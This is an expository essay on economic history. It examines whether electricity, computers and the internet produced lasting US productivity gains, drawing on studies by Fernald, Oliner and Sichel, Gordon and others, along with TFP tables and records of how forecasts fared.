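If electricity reliably produced a productivity surge, other countries that electrified should have had one too. In *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, Ristuccia and Solomou compared electricity use per worker and output per hour or per worker in manufacturing across the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. Where they had enough data, they used statistical filters to separate lasting changes in growth from booms and slumps.

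Ristuccia and Solomou found a clear acceleration in the United States, though it was mild compared with the large swings around it. In Britain and Japan, growth sped up gradually throughout the period between the wars. French productivity grew quickly in the 1920s and then stagnated in the 1930s. In Germany, growth was 2.8 percent a year from 1925 to 1938, compared with 2.1 percent before 1914, but yearly growth varied so much that the difference could be chance. These four countries had adopted electricity along similar paths, so Ristuccia and Solomou conclude that a general-purpose technology does not bring a predictable productivity gain.

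A British census also gave figures for 108 manufacturing industries in 1930 and 1935. Electricity was spreading almost everywhere, and its use grew faster than output in 79 of the industries. But the correlation between growth in electricity per worker and growth in labour productivity was only 0.22, so differences in electrification account for about 5 percent of the differences in productivity growth between industries.

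This is good evidence against a uniform surge, but weaker evidence that electricity didn't matter. For most of the period, American workers used about three times as much electricity as European workers, partly because it was cheaper. British manufacturers paid about 50 percent more per unit in 1935. By the mid-1930s the other four countries had only reached the US level of about 1920, so some of their gains could have come after the study's data end. The British figures cover just five years, during a slump and recovery.

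Ristuccia and Solomou had earlier read much of the same evidence more favourably. Their 2002 paper, *Electricity Diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity*, covered all of these countries except France, but not the British industries. It reported that productivity growth sped up everywhere except Germany and that the speed-up was correlated with the spread of electricity.

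Differences between countries suggest that the gains depended on more than the technology. Ristuccia and Solomou suggest that France lost its gains in the 1930s by keeping its currency tied to gold, and that repeated economic shocks held Germany back. Bakker and colleagues point to how efficiently firms used their equipment. German and American factories used similar techniques in many modern industries, but German output per hour in manufacturing fell from 60 percent of the American level in 1909 to 45 percent in 1936. Slightly more than half of the 1936 gap came from inefficient German production. Many German firms belonged to cartels, which protected them from competition.

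#### Evidence from hydroelectric plants

Comparing industries by how many motors they bought can mislead, because thriving industries may buy more motors. *Powering Up Productivity*, by Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, avoids this problem by using data on industries in each US county from 1890 to 1940. It compares them by how close they were to early hydroelectric plants and how much energy the industry used before electricity arrived. An energy-intensive industry near one of these plants had more to gain from electricity than the same industry far away, or than a nearby industry that used little energy. Neither the plants' location nor an industry's earlier energy use depended on how well the local firms were doing.

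One study finds that electricity raised labour productivity quickly and that the gains lasted, contrary to the usual account of a long delay. After electrifying, firms soon bought more equipment and reorganised their work. Productivity rose without any growth in employment where firms were initially large, while output and employment both grew where they were initially small.

These results can fit with David's forty-year lag. Factories with access to cheap power could have benefited quickly while the national figures hardly moved, because few factories had such access and many owners were still using old plants. In that case, the delay came mostly from slow adoption, and less from firms taking decades to learn how to use motors once they had them. A national productivity boost can therefore build slowly even when each adopter gains quickly.

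The lasting gains could still be a level effect, in which firms near a hydroelectric plant pulled ahead once and then kept their lead. Because the method compares places and industries, it also can't detect any benefit that reached all of them equally.

### Did the boost last ten years or fifty?

A boost from unit drive alone would have been short-lived. By 1929 electric motors made up 78 percent of factory driving capacity, so most of the conversion was over. The total power of the motors that drove machines grew by 6.2 percent a year in the 1920s and 2.9 percent in the 1930s. TFP growth in manufacturing also fell, from 4.7 to 2.3 percent a year. When Bakker and colleagues repeated their regression for 1929 to 1941, they found no relationship between growth in motor power and TFP growth.

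However, TFP growth in the whole economy kept rising. The table gives the figures Bakker and colleagues assembled for the American private economy. They designed their own estimates, which end in 1941, to be comparable with the official figures they use from 1948.

| Period | TFP growth (percent a year) |
|---|---|
| 1899–1909 | 0.93 |
| 1909–19 | 0.64 |
| 1919–29 | 1.63 |
| 1929–41 | 1.86 |
| 1948–60 | 1.98 |
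| 1960–73 | 2.21 |
| 1973–89 | 0.48 |

Most TFP growth came from manufacturing in the 1920s and from the rest of the economy in the 1930s. Manufacturing's contribution to national TFP growth fell from about 1.2 points a year to about 0.6, while the rest of the economy's rose from about 0.4 to about 1.3. The contribution of wholesale and retail trade rose from 0.13 points to 0.49, as lorries and larger shops changed how goods reached customers, and farming's contribution doubled. Electricity continued to help in a different way, through TFP growth in power utilities and electrical machinery, which added 0.16 points a year in the 1930s, more than twice as much as in the 1920s.

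#### Gordon's one big wave

The economist Robert Gordon treats the whole period as "one big wave". By his 2016 estimates, as Bakker and colleagues report them, TFP grew by 0.46 percent a year from 1890 to 1920, 1.89 percent from 1920 to 1970 and 0.64 percent from 1970 to 2014. He attributes the wave to four clusters of "great inventions": electricity; the internal combustion engine, with later developments such as interstate highways and supermarkets; chemicals and medicines; and entertainment, communication and information. In his account, the slow growth since 1970 looks like a return to normal, because the inventions could happen only once.

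Bakker and colleagues agree that growth was much faster in the middle of the century, but they don't agree that the great inventions dominated it. They found that the industries in Gordon's clusters contributed 38 percent of total TFP growth from 1899 to 1941. The three industries that contributed most were wholesale and retail trade, railways and farming, and only the first is on their list of great-invention industries. Counting spillovers to other manufacturers raises the great inventions' share to about 50 percent in the 1920s and 55 percent in the 1930s.

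These shares depend heavily on how wholesale and retail trade is classified. Bakker and colleagues put it in the internal combustion cluster because motor transport changed the industry, but shops could have improved for other reasons too. Without trade, the great inventions' direct share falls from 38 to 21 percent for the whole period and from 45 to 18 percent for the 1930s. Gordon could reply that railways and farms also used the new inventions, such as tractors, pesticides and fertiliser made with large amounts of electricity. An estimate based on each industry's own TFP growth will miss these benefits unless they appear in the spillover regression, which showed no spillovers outside manufacturing.

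In the published version of their study (2019), Bakker and colleagues conclude that the great inventions were important but less dominant than those of the British Industrial Revolution. They instead emphasise conditions that helped American firms improve in many industries at once. Schooling was spreading quickly, companies spent far more on research than British firms did, and competition pushed weak producers out. Their breakdown by industry stops in 1941, so it can't show what drove the even faster growth after the Second World War.

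#### Field and the 1930s

The economic historian Alexander Field argued in 2003 that the years from 1929 to 1941 were the most technologically progressive of the twentieth century. This is surprising because the period includes the Great Depression, but hard times also forced changes, such as railways closing unprofitable track and weaker car factories shutting for good. Field first estimated that TFP in the private economy outside farming grew by 2.31 percent a year.

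Bakker and colleagues agree that growth was fast but think Field overstated it. He relied on Kendrick's figures, which counted gains from better-educated workers and a shift towards more productive types of equipment as TFP. Allowing for both lowers Kendrick's estimate of TFP growth in the whole private economy from 2.27 to 1.86 percent a year, below the rates of the 1950s and 1960s.

Field also thought the Depression hid some of the progress. Unemployment was still 9.9 percent in 1941, compared with 3.8 percent in 1948, and TFP tends to be lower when firms have spare capacity. He used the past relationship between unemployment and TFP to estimate that TFP would have been 5.6 percent higher in 1941 at full employment, which adds 0.47 points a year to TFP growth over twelve years. Bakker and colleagues reply that the 9.9 percent includes people working on government relief projects. Without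 them, unemployment was about 6 percent and the adjustment shrinks to 0.17 points. They doubt even this is justified, because manufacturing wages rose by 10.6 percent in 1941, a sign that employers were already short of workers.

Of the alternative assumptions they test, only Field's full adjustment would make the 1930s the fastest period. The dispute affects the shape of the boost more than its length. In both sides' figures, the fast period ran from about 1920 to 1973, and growth did not fall back after electricity's best decade.

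Whether the boost lasted ten years or fifty therefore depends on which changes are counted. The gain from putting a motor on every machine was mostly over in about ten years. The fifty years of fast growth came from a series of changes in different industries, many of which did not involve electricity. This resembles the overlapping light bulbs that Baily and colleagues describe, in which one invention after another keeps growth high. But nobody in the 1920s could have known from the growth in manufacturing that shops, farms and railways would be the next sources of growth.

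### Why growth slowed after 1973

TFP growth fell from 2.21 percent a year in 1960–73 to 0.48 percent in 1973–89. If the earlier rate had continued, TFP in 1989 would have been about 32 percent higher. Economists have proposed several causes, but none has won general agreement.

Gordon's explanation is that once nearly every home and factory had electricity and lorries could reach every town, there was little left to gain from spreading the great inventions further. This accounts well for how long the slowdown lasted, but less well for how suddenly it began. The gains from inventions that spread along S-curves should fade gradually, and TFP growth was higher in 1960–73 than in any earlier period in the table.

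David saw the productivity slowdown of the 1970s and 1980s as a gap between technologies, when the gains from older ones were fading and firms had not yet learned to use computers well. His *Computer and Dynamo* stresses that the transition from one technological era to the next can be slow and uncertain. American manufacturing had a similar gap before the First World War, when TFP grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades while factories were starting to use electricity. David's account, unlike Gordon's, predicts a recovery.

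Other explanations involve changes in the early 1970s. Oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, which made energy-hungry machines and vehicles less worth using. The timing fits, but TFP growth did not return to its earlier rate after oil prices collapsed in 1986. Another explanation is that most of the interstate highway network had opened by the early 1970s, and a country gains much more from its first national road network than from widening it. This is close to Gordon's explanation, since he counts highways among the results of the internal combustion engine, but it gives a more definite date for the end of the gains.

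Another possible cause is the fall in research spending, which peaked as a share of American output in the mid-1960s and then declined for more than a decade. That could have left fewer new ideas to put to use in the 1970s. Some economists have also blamed the many young and inexperienced workers who started jobs in those years. Their arrival may help explain slower growth in output per hour, but it can't directly explain the fall in TFP growth, because the official TFP figures already adjust for the age and education of workers.

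Productivity growth slowed in Western Europe and Japan at about the same time. This counts against causes specific to the United States, such as its highways and research budget. It fits better with the oil shock, or with the exhaustion of technologies that all rich countries used. But Europe and Japan also had a separate reason to slow down, because they had grown quickly after the war partly by adopting American methods, and by the 1970s they had fewer left to adopt.

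## Computers and the American productivity surge of 1995 to 2004

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", a puzzle economists call the Solow paradox. American companies had spent billions of dollars on computers, but output per hour in the business sector had grown by only about 1.5 percent a year since the early 1970s. Fernald and Wang (2015), in *The Recent Rise and Fall of Rapid Productivity Growth*, calculate that this growth rate more than doubled between 1995 and 2003, to about its pre-1973 level, and then fell back to roughly its pre-1995 pace.

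Most economists who have studied the surge attribute much of it to information technology (IT), meaning computers, software and communications equipment. They disagree about how much of the gain came from making IT, how much from buying it and how much from reorganising work around it. The answer affects how long the boost seems to have lasted, because the three kinds of gain arrived at different times.

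### Why computers added little before 1995

Before 1995 computers were a tiny part of what American businesses owned. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, therefore found the weak productivity figures unsurprising and thought expectations had been unrealistic. The stock of computer hardware grew by about 17 percent a year between 1991 and 1995, but hardware earned only 1.4 percent of business income. Multiplying the two gives hardware's contribution to output growth, about a quarter of a percentage point a year. Software and communications equipment raised the total for IT to about half a point. Steam engines also added little to growth in the early 1800s because they were a small share of capital.

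Oliner and Sichel estimated what a computer earns from the cost of owning it, because its earnings can't be observed directly. In 1997 a personal computer had to earn about 68 percent of its value in a year. About 30 percentage points covered depreciation, 34 covered the fall in computer prices relative to other prices, and 4 were the ordinary return that any investment has to make. This method assumes that firms invest sensibly. If companies had bought computers that did nothing useful, growth accounting would still have included a normal return on them, and the waste would have appeared as lower TFP growth.

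*The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) reviews the common explanations for the paradox, starting with the small share of computers in output and in the capital stock. Others thought the technology itself was disappointing. *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence* (Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh, 2007) describes how the economist Paul Krugman considered in 1993 whether the gains were merely late, rejected the idea, and worried that productivity growth might fall further. Growth accelerated around 1995.

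### The rise of the late 1990s

Labour productivity in American businesses outside farming grew by about 1.6 percent a year from 1991 to 1995 and nearly 2.7 percent a year from 1996 to 1999. Oliner and Sichel divided the rise as follows.

| Source of the rise in labour productivity growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More IT capital per hour worked | 0.45 |
| More efficient production of IT | 0.37 |
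| More efficient production of everything else | 0.30 |
| Other capital and labour quality | −0.10 |
| Total | 1.04 |

The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding. Using and making IT together account for nearly four-fifths of the rise. In their summary, Oliner and Sichel gave a more cautious figure of two-thirds because they counted only the chips used in computers, not those in other products.

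The acceleration began with chips in the mid-1990s, when competition among chipmakers shortened the time between generations from three years to two. Jorgenson and colleagues report that the price of IT equipment, adjusted for quality, fell by 3.5 percent a year from 1973 to 1995 and by 8.6 percent a year from 1995 to 2000. Firms responded by increasing their investment in IT equipment by 22 percent a year, after adjusting for the fall in prices. The faster progress at chipmakers counted as TFP growth, and the purchases counted as capital deepening in every industry that bought the equipment.

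Oliner and Sichel inferred the efficiency of chipmakers from falling prices, much as Crafts had done for steam power. Prices can also fall because makers accept lower profits, so Oliner and Sichel checked Intel, the largest chipmaker, and found that its profit had risen from 20 percent of sales in 1990–95 to 25 percent in 1996–99. But *Explaining a Productive Decade* (Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh, 2007) cites later research that found chipmakers' margins narrowed between 1995 and 2001, so some of the apparent gain in efficiency came from narrower margins.

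#### How firm the split is

Estimates of how much computers contributed to growth varied widely. Oliner and Sichel estimated that using computer hardware added about 0.6 percentage points a year to output growth in the late 1990s. Karl Whelan put the figure above 0.8 points because he assumed that most computers stay fully productive until firms scrap them. Jorgenson and Stiroh got 0.36 points, partly because they measured a broader economy that included the services people get from their own homes and cars. Michael Kiley got a negative number. He assumed that installing new computers disrupts a firm's work, and firms were installing so many that the disruption outweighed the benefits.

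Robert Gordon agreed that IT mattered, but in 1999 he argued that more efficient production of computers explained the whole rise in the trend of productivity growth. By his later figures, output per hour in computer manufacturing grew by 25 percent a year before the end of 1995, when computers were about 0.9 percent of business output, and by 35 percent a year afterwards, when they were about 1.5 percent. The industry's contribution to national productivity growth therefore rose by about 0.3 percentage points, from 0.2 to 0.5. Gordon had estimated that the national trend rose by the same 0.3 points once he removed the effects of the economic boom and of changes in how statisticians measured prices, which implied that other firms' use of computers explained none of the rise.

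Gordon's argument depended on how much of the rise was temporary, and it weakened as new data arrived. After a revision of the national accounts in October 1999, he raised his estimate of the change in trend to about 0.5 points, which allowed for some gains elsewhere. With data up to 2006, Oliner and colleagues tested two ways a boom can distort productivity figures. Longer working weeks raise measured TFP, and installing new equipment lowers it. In 1995–2000 the two effects were about 0.1 points each and nearly cancelled out. IT still accounted for the whole acceleration from 1973–95 to 1995–2000.

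### Gains among the firms that used computers

The technology boom ended in 2000. Share prices in the sector collapsed, and investment in IT equipment, which had been growing by 22 percent a year, grew by less than 2 percent a year from 2000 to 2005. Productivity growth still rose, from 2.5 percent a year in 1995–2000 to 2.9 percent in 2000–06, according to Oliner and colleagues, though many analysts had expected it to fall.

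The gains had moved to other industries. Fernald divided American private business into groups and measured TFP growth in each. The table gives his results in percent a year, with each group's average share of business output.

| Industries | Share of output | 1987–95 | 1995–2000 | 2000–04 | 2004–07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT producers | 5% | 10.5 | 16.5 | 11.8 | 9.0 |
| Heavy users of IT | 35% | 0.4 | 0.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
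| Light users of IT | 34% | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Natural resources, construction, real estate and finance | 26% | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.3 | −1.4 |
| All private business | 100% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 0.6 |

In the late 1990s, IT producers contributed about half of all total factor productivity (TFP) growth while producing a twentieth of output. From 2000 to 2004, heavy users of IT, such as wholesalers, broadcasters and chemical companies, contributed about 1.4 of the 2.2 percentage points of TFP growth. Their TFP growth then fell almost to its pre-1995 rate.

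Fernald's explanation is that firms had to reorganise before they could benefit from IT. Retailers used it to change how they managed sales, stock and deliveries. Shops that did this well expanded, and less capable ones closed. Makers of industrial valves used IT to switch from large batches of standard products to customised ones, which required new skills and ways of managing people. Factories in the 1920s had made similar changes when they adopted unit drive.

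Reorganising also distorts the productivity statistics. Suppose a retailer has 100 staff, and in 1998 ten of them stop serving customers to design a new stock-ordering system. The official figures count the sales but not the new way of working, so measured output falls by 10 percent. When the project ends in 2002 and they return to serving customers, measured output rises by 11 percent with the same staff, even if the new system has not yet improved anything.

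On this account, the statistics understated productivity growth in the late 1990s, when firms were investing heavily in reorganisation, and overstated it afterwards. Fernald reports that the stock of IT capital grew by 16 percent a year from 1995 to 2000 and by 8 percent a year over the next four years. If reorganisation slowed along with it, the change from understatement to overstatement explains about 0.5 of the 0.8 percentage points by which Oliner and colleagues found that TFP growth rose after 2000. When they count the unmeasured investment as output, labour productivity grew fastest from 1995 to 2000, which would mean that the boost began to fade around 2000, several years earlier than in the published figures.

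This correction assumes that spending on reorganisation rises and falls with spending on IT. Martin Baily, in a comment published with Oliner and colleagues' study, thought this was a poor substitute for measuring reorganisation directly. He pointed out that when other researchers applied the same model to Britain, the effects were mostly insignificant and in the wrong direction.

#### Cost-cutting as a rival explanation

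Gordon instead attributed the strong productivity figures of the early 2000s to "savage cost cutting and layoffs" by companies whose profits had fallen sharply after the boom. Oliner and colleagues tested this idea on 60 industries. Industries whose profits had shrunk most as a share of output between 1997 and 2001 increased output per hour about 3 points a year faster than the others from 2001 to 2004, and their hours worked grew about 2 points a year more slowly. These gains were probably a one-off, since a firm can't keep raising productivity by shedding surplus staff.

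Oliner and colleagues also found evidence against the view that IT users drove the second phase. Industries that relied heavily on IT in 1995 had productivity gains 1.5 to 2 points a year larger over the next ten years, but heavy use of IT in 2000 didn't predict which industries would speed up after 2000. Fernald, using later data, did find a large burst among heavy users in those years.

Oliner and colleagues compared labour productivity across all 60 industries, while Fernald compared TFP and excluded natural resources, construction, real estate and finance. Figures for single industries are noisy, and economists have questioned how reliably the official data identify the heavy users of IT. The role of IT in the late 1990s is therefore better established than its role after 2000, when cost-cutting probably explains part of the growth.

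### When the surge ended

Fernald's break tests on labour productivity put the start of the surge between 1995 and 1997 and its end between late 2003 and early 2006. The same test on TFP, adjusted for how hard firms worked their people and machines, puts the end in the first quarter of 2005. All these end dates fall before the recession that began in December 2007, so it can't have started the slowdown.

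The housing boom is a more plausible explanation, since it was under way when productivity slowed. But the slowdown was larger outside construction, finance and natural resources, the industries that were unusual in those years. Annual TFP growth fell by 1.1 percentage points in those industries after 2004, and by 1.7 points in the rest of the economy. Almost all of that 1.7-point fall came from industries that produce IT or use it heavily. TFP growth rose slightly in industries that use little IT.

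The housing boom could also have hurt productivity growth indirectly, for example by changing how easily new firms could borrow against property. To test this, Fernald compared states where house prices rose by different amounts. Prices may rise because a state's economy is doing well, so he used only the part of each rise that he could attribute to geography, such as coasts and steep land that limit building. States with bigger housing booms did not have a bigger fall in productivity growth between 1997–2004 and 2004–07. House prices explained 5 percent or less of the differences between states, and productivity growth among heavy users of IT slowed slightly less where prices had risen most.

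After 2004, output per worker in industries that used IT heavily grew more slowly in all 50 states, though not in the District of Columbia. The typical slowdown was about 1.8 percentage points a year. Industries that used less IT slowed in only 35 of the 51 places, typically by about 0.6 points. Wholesale trade, which IT had transformed, slowed in all 51. A slowdown that began in particular housing markets would not have been so uniform.

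Fernald concluded that firms had picked the "low-hanging fruit" of IT. After a retailer has rebuilt its supply chain around computers, faster computers bring smaller improvements. He saw the IT revolution, at least up to 2014, as a one-time rise in the level of productivity that looked like faster growth while it was happening. By Oliner and colleagues' figures, output per hour in 2006 was about 14 percent higher than if growth had stayed at its 1973–95 rate.

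#### DeLong's objection

The economist Brad DeLong read the same numbers differently in Equitable Growth's *I Draw a Different Message from John Fernald’s Calculations than He Does* (2014). By Fernald's estimates, potential output, which is what an economy can produce when people and machines are working at normal rates, grew by 3.2 percent a year from the start of 2003 to the end of 2007 and by 1.45 percent a year afterwards. DeLong inferred a small slowdown in the mid-2000s, as the effects of IT began to fade, and a much larger one caused by the financial crisis and the weak recovery. He thought economists were wrong to assume that recessions leave the long-run trend untouched, though he said he was hesitant to disagree with Fernald.

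DeLong is right about potential output, but potential output depends on hours worked and investment as well as productivity. Firms invest less when demand is weak, and Fernald notes that capital had grown at its slowest pace since the Second World War. There is less sign that the crisis further damaged productivity. TFP in private business grew by 0.6 percent a year in 2004–07 and 0.9 percent a year in 2007–11, although part of that improvement came from less skilled workers losing their jobs, which raised the average skill of those who remained. DeLong's pre-crisis period also starts in early 2003, so it includes most of a year of the surge. Still, nobody can observe how fast TFP would have grown without the crisis, and it might have recovered somewhat from the slow years of 2004–07.

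### What forecasters expected

Economists' many forecasts during the surge missed both its start and its end. The table compares forecasts of yearly growth in labour productivity with what followed. The 2007 forecasts come from comparisons published that year by Jorgenson and colleagues and by Oliner and colleagues.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast (percent a year) | Growth that followed |
|---|---|---|
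| Congressional Budget Office, January 1997 | 1.2 | About 2.7 from the end of 1995 to the end of 2006 |
| Congressional Budget Office, January 2001 | 2.7 | About 2.8 in 2000–06, then much slower |
| Gordon, 2007 | 2.0 | 1.5 in 2007–19 |
| Oliner and colleagues, 2007 | 2.25 | 1.5 in 2007–19 |
| Congressional Budget Office, January 2007 | 2.3 | 1.5 in 2007–19 |
| Jorgenson and colleagues, 2007 | 2.5 | 1.5 in 2007–19 |
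| Council of Economic Advisers, 2007 | 2.6 | 1.5 in 2007–19 |

The comparison with later growth is approximate, because most of these forecasts cover about ten years and Jorgenson and colleagues' figure is for a broader measure of the economy. Even so, every forecast from 2007 was too high, and Gordon, the most sceptical about IT, came closest.

The Congressional Budget Office, which makes the economic forecasts behind the US budget, more than doubled its productivity forecast between 1997 and 2001. Over the same four years, average productivity growth in the previous decade, as reported at the time, rose from 0.7 to 2.2 percent. The office raised its forecast after growth had picked up, and the forecast peaked when more than half of the surge was over. The change also affected budget policy. In 1997 the office forecast a deficit of $278 billion for 2007, and by 2001 it forecast a surplus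 of $573 billion for the same year. Jorgenson and colleagues attribute much of that difference to the higher productivity forecast.

Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan suggested as early as 1996 that computers might raise productivity before the end of the century, and they did. In January 2000 he said that people looking back from 2010 might see either a "once-in-a-century acceleration of innovation" or one more speculative bubble. In August 2006 his successor, Ben Bernanke, said that recent data gave little reason to rethink the long-term productivity trend, which forecasters then put at just below 2.5 percent. The surge had already ended by all of Fernald's dates. As late as January 2009, all 16 Federal Reserve policymakers expected the economy to grow by at least 2.5 percent a year in the long run. A few years later, Fernald estimated long-run growth at 2.1 percent.

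#### Why the 2007 forecasts were too high

Jorgenson and colleagues wrote in February 2007 that there was little evidence that the technology-led resurgence was over. Their main forecast was productivity growth of 2.5 percent a year, based on averages for 1990 to 2005, which included slow years as well as the surge. Their optimistic forecast of 3.0 percent assumed that the conditions of 1995–2005 would continue, and their pessimistic forecast of 1.4 percent assumed a return to those of 1973–95. Actual growth was close to the pessimistic forecast.

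The speed of progress in chips and computers mattered little to the forecast. The formula behind the forecast puts the gap between the main and pessimistic cases at about 1.1 points, and slower efficiency gains in making IT account for less than 0.1 points of it. About half comes from firms switching more slowly to equipment such as computers, which has to earn more each year because it loses value quickly. Most of the rest comes from slower TFP growth outside the IT industry. The forecast therefore depended mainly on how the rest of the economy would use IT, which was the hardest part to predict.

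Forecasters knew they might be wrong. Using a statistical model that updates its estimate of the trend as new data arrive, Oliner and colleagues estimated that trend productivity growth was between 1.3 and 3.2 percent a year. That range included both a return to the slow growth of the 1970s and a continuation of the surge. They also warned that economists "do not have a stellar track record" in forecasting productivity trends.

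#### Revisions to the data

Early official figures showed neither the start nor the end of the surge. In February 1997 the government estimated that productivity had grown by just 0.8 percent in 1996, which made the first year of the surge look like another poor one. A year later it revised the figure to 1.9 percent, and by 2007 the estimate was 2.7 percent.

Later, the published figures overstated productivity growth instead. In March 2004 they showed growth of 3.8 percent a year from 2000 to 2003, but by August 2005 revisions had cut this to 3.4 percent. A few economists, including Fernald, suggested in 2007 and 2008 that productivity might be slowing, but the official figures obscured the slowdown until 2010.

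When Fernald first circulated his study in late 2011 and early 2012, he forecast that output per hour across the whole economy would grow 1.6 percent a year, which was low compared with other forecasts. By early 2014 many forecasters expected growth of 1.6 percent or less. That year, about ten years after the slowdown began, the Congressional Budget Office estimated for the first time that TFP had grown more slowly after 2004 than in the 1990s.

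## The internet and smartphones since 2004

After 2004 Americans took up broadband, smartphones, social media and cloud computing, in which firms rent computing power over the internet instead of buying their own machines. Broadband reached about 12 percent of the population in 2004 and about 80 percent of households in 2015. Productivity growth still slowed. *The Highs and Lows of Productivity Growth* (Foerster, Matthes and Seitelman, 2020) reports that TFP in American business grew by 2 percent a year from 1996 to 2004 and by 0.4 percent a year from then through 2019. That was slower than the 0.6 percent a year from 1974 to 1995, when few people had used the internet.

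Syverson (2016) calculated in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* that if labour productivity had kept growing at its 1995–2004 rate, the United States would have produced about $2.7 trillion more in 2015, or $8,400 per person.

Weak investment explains some of the slow growth in output per hour, but little of the slow growth in TFP. In *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) found that output per hour in business grew by only 0.7 percent a year from 2010 to 2014, compared with 1.9 percent from 2004 to 2010. Capital per hour worked had stopped growing, while TFP growth was about 0.5 percent a year in both periods.

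### What computers still contributed

IT kept adding to productivity growth after the surge, but no more than it had before the surge. *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013) updates the growth accounting that Oliner and Sichel had applied to the 1990s. The table shows its results for US nonfarm businesses, in percentage points a year.

| Source of labour productivity growth | 1974–95 | 1995–2004 | 2004–12 |
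|---|---|---|---|
| More IT capital per hour worked | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| More efficient production of IT | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Total from IT | 0.77 | 1.50 | 0.64 |
| TFP growth in the rest of business | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Everything else | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Labour productivity growth | 1.56 | 3.06 | 1.56 |

IT still accounted for about 40 percent of growth after 2004. Its contribution declined partly because factories moved abroad. Between 2000 and 2012, the share of American business output that came from making computers, communications equipment and chips fell by more than 70 percent, so progress in making them added less to American productivity.

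Other estimates of IT's contribution are higher. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, reports that David Byrne and Carol Corrado put it at 1.4 percentage points a year from 2004 to 2014. Output per hour in business grew by only about 1.4 percent a year over that decade, so on this estimate the rest of the economy added almost nothing. A higher estimate attributes more of the growth to IT but doesn't change the total.

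#### Better chips, slower growth

One possible reason for the slowdown is that chips stopped improving, and the official price figures seemed to support this. In those figures, quality-adjusted microprocessor prices fell by about 50 percent a year from the late 1990s to 2007, then more slowly each year until they barely fell in 2012.

Byrne, Oliner and Sichel thought these figures were wrong. Intel had largely stopped cutting the list prices of its older chips when it released better ones, and was probably selling them at a discount instead, which an index based on list prices would miss. Their new index, which used only each chip's launch price and adjusted for performance, fell by 36 percent a year from 2006 to 2011.

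Chip technology also progressed rapidly. Chipmakers count a new generation each time they make the smallest feature on a chip 30 percent narrower, which halves the area it needs. The time between generations fell from three years to about two in the 1990s, and was still only 2.3 years from 2003 to 2012. Users noticed less of this progress than before. Chips had begun to overheat at higher speeds, so from 2006 Intel relied more on putting several processors on each chip. Performance on standard tests improved by about 30 percent a year from 2001 to 2012, which was fast but slower than in the 1990s.

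#### How the projection fared

Byrne, Oliner and Sichel concluded that the IT revolution was not over. They projected that labour productivity would grow by 1.8 percent a year over the next five to ten years, with a plausible range of 0.9 to 2.8 percent. They projected 2.5 percent in a more optimistic scenario with faster progress in IT and more innovation elsewhere.

The projection was much too high for the first five years. On the figures that Bontadini and colleagues use, growth was 0.8 percent a year from 2012 to 2017, below the bottom of the range. It rose to 2.0 percent a year from 2017 to 2024, averaging about 1.5 percent over the whole period. The comparison is rough because the two studies may not cover exactly the same businesses.

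The Congressional Budget Office lowered its forecast of labour productivity growth just as growth was recovering. Its ten-year forecast fell from 1.8 percent in 2016 to 1.5 percent in 2017, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Unpacking the AI-Productivity Paradox*. The office had made the opposite mistake in 2001, when it raised its forecast late in the productivity surge.

Foerster and colleagues tried to allow for such turning points with a regime-switching model. In their estimates, periods of fast or slow TFP growth last about 15 years on average, and there was a 75 percent chance that the economy was still in a slow period at the end of 2019. They forecast TFP growth of 0.6 percent in 2025 if the slow period continued, and 1.1 percent when they allowed for a switch. The Bureau of Labor Statistics later put the 2025 figure at 0.8 percent, but that is only one year of data.

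### Were the gains real but unmeasured?

Many of the new services are free, so their value hardly appears in national output. If statisticians were missing more than they used to, the slowdown could be partly an illusion. But they had always missed something. Mobile phones, for example, entered the US consumer price index about ten years after they went on sale, when their price had already fallen by about 80 percent.

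Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf corrected the official figures for known errors. They used better price data for computers and communications equipment, made rougher corrections for software and specialised equipment, and counted spending on intangibles such as training and reorganisation as investment. The corrections added 0.49 points a year to labour productivity growth in 1995–2004 but only 0.18 points in 2004–14, so the slowdown between the two periods grew from 1.8 points to 2.1.

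Errors in measuring computer prices hid less productivity growth in 2014 than in the late 1990s. The measurement had got worse, but the United States was making far fewer computers. Computers and communications equipment fell from 2.9 percent of business output in the late 1990s to 0.5 percent in 2014. If official figures overstate the growth in their prices by 10 points a year, they understate annual productivity growth by about 0.3 points at the late-1990s share and 0.05 points at the 2014 share.

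Further corrections for cheaper imports, better internet connections, online shopping and new oil and gas drilling methods narrowed the slowdown by about 0.2 points. After all the corrections, the slowdown was still slightly larger than in the official data. It was also clear in industries whose output is fairly easy to measure, such as manufacturing, retail and utilities.

Free services such as Facebook and Google Search are harder to account for. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf compare them to playing football with one's children. The ball a family buys counts as output, but the value the family gets from spending time playing with it doesn't. Better free services make people's leisure more enjoyable without raising what an hour of paid work produces. Erik Brynjolfsson and Joo Hee Oh estimated the growing value of these services from the time people spend online. Including their estimate would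 add about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth, or about a sixth of the slowdown.

Software is the weakest part of this analysis because it is difficult to price and its share of American IT investment rose from 39 to 48 percent. When Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf assumed that software prices had fallen 5 percentage points a year faster than the official figures show, but only after 2004, labour productivity growth rose by about 0.1 percentage points.

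#### Syverson's four tests

Syverson asked whether unmeasured gains could plausibly reach $2.7 trillion a year. He first compared the 30 rich countries with enough data. Labour productivity growth slowed in 29 of them, and the slowdown was no larger where more households had broadband or where IT industries made up more of the economy. If statisticians were failing to count digital goods, the slowdown should have looked largest in the countries with the most of those goods.

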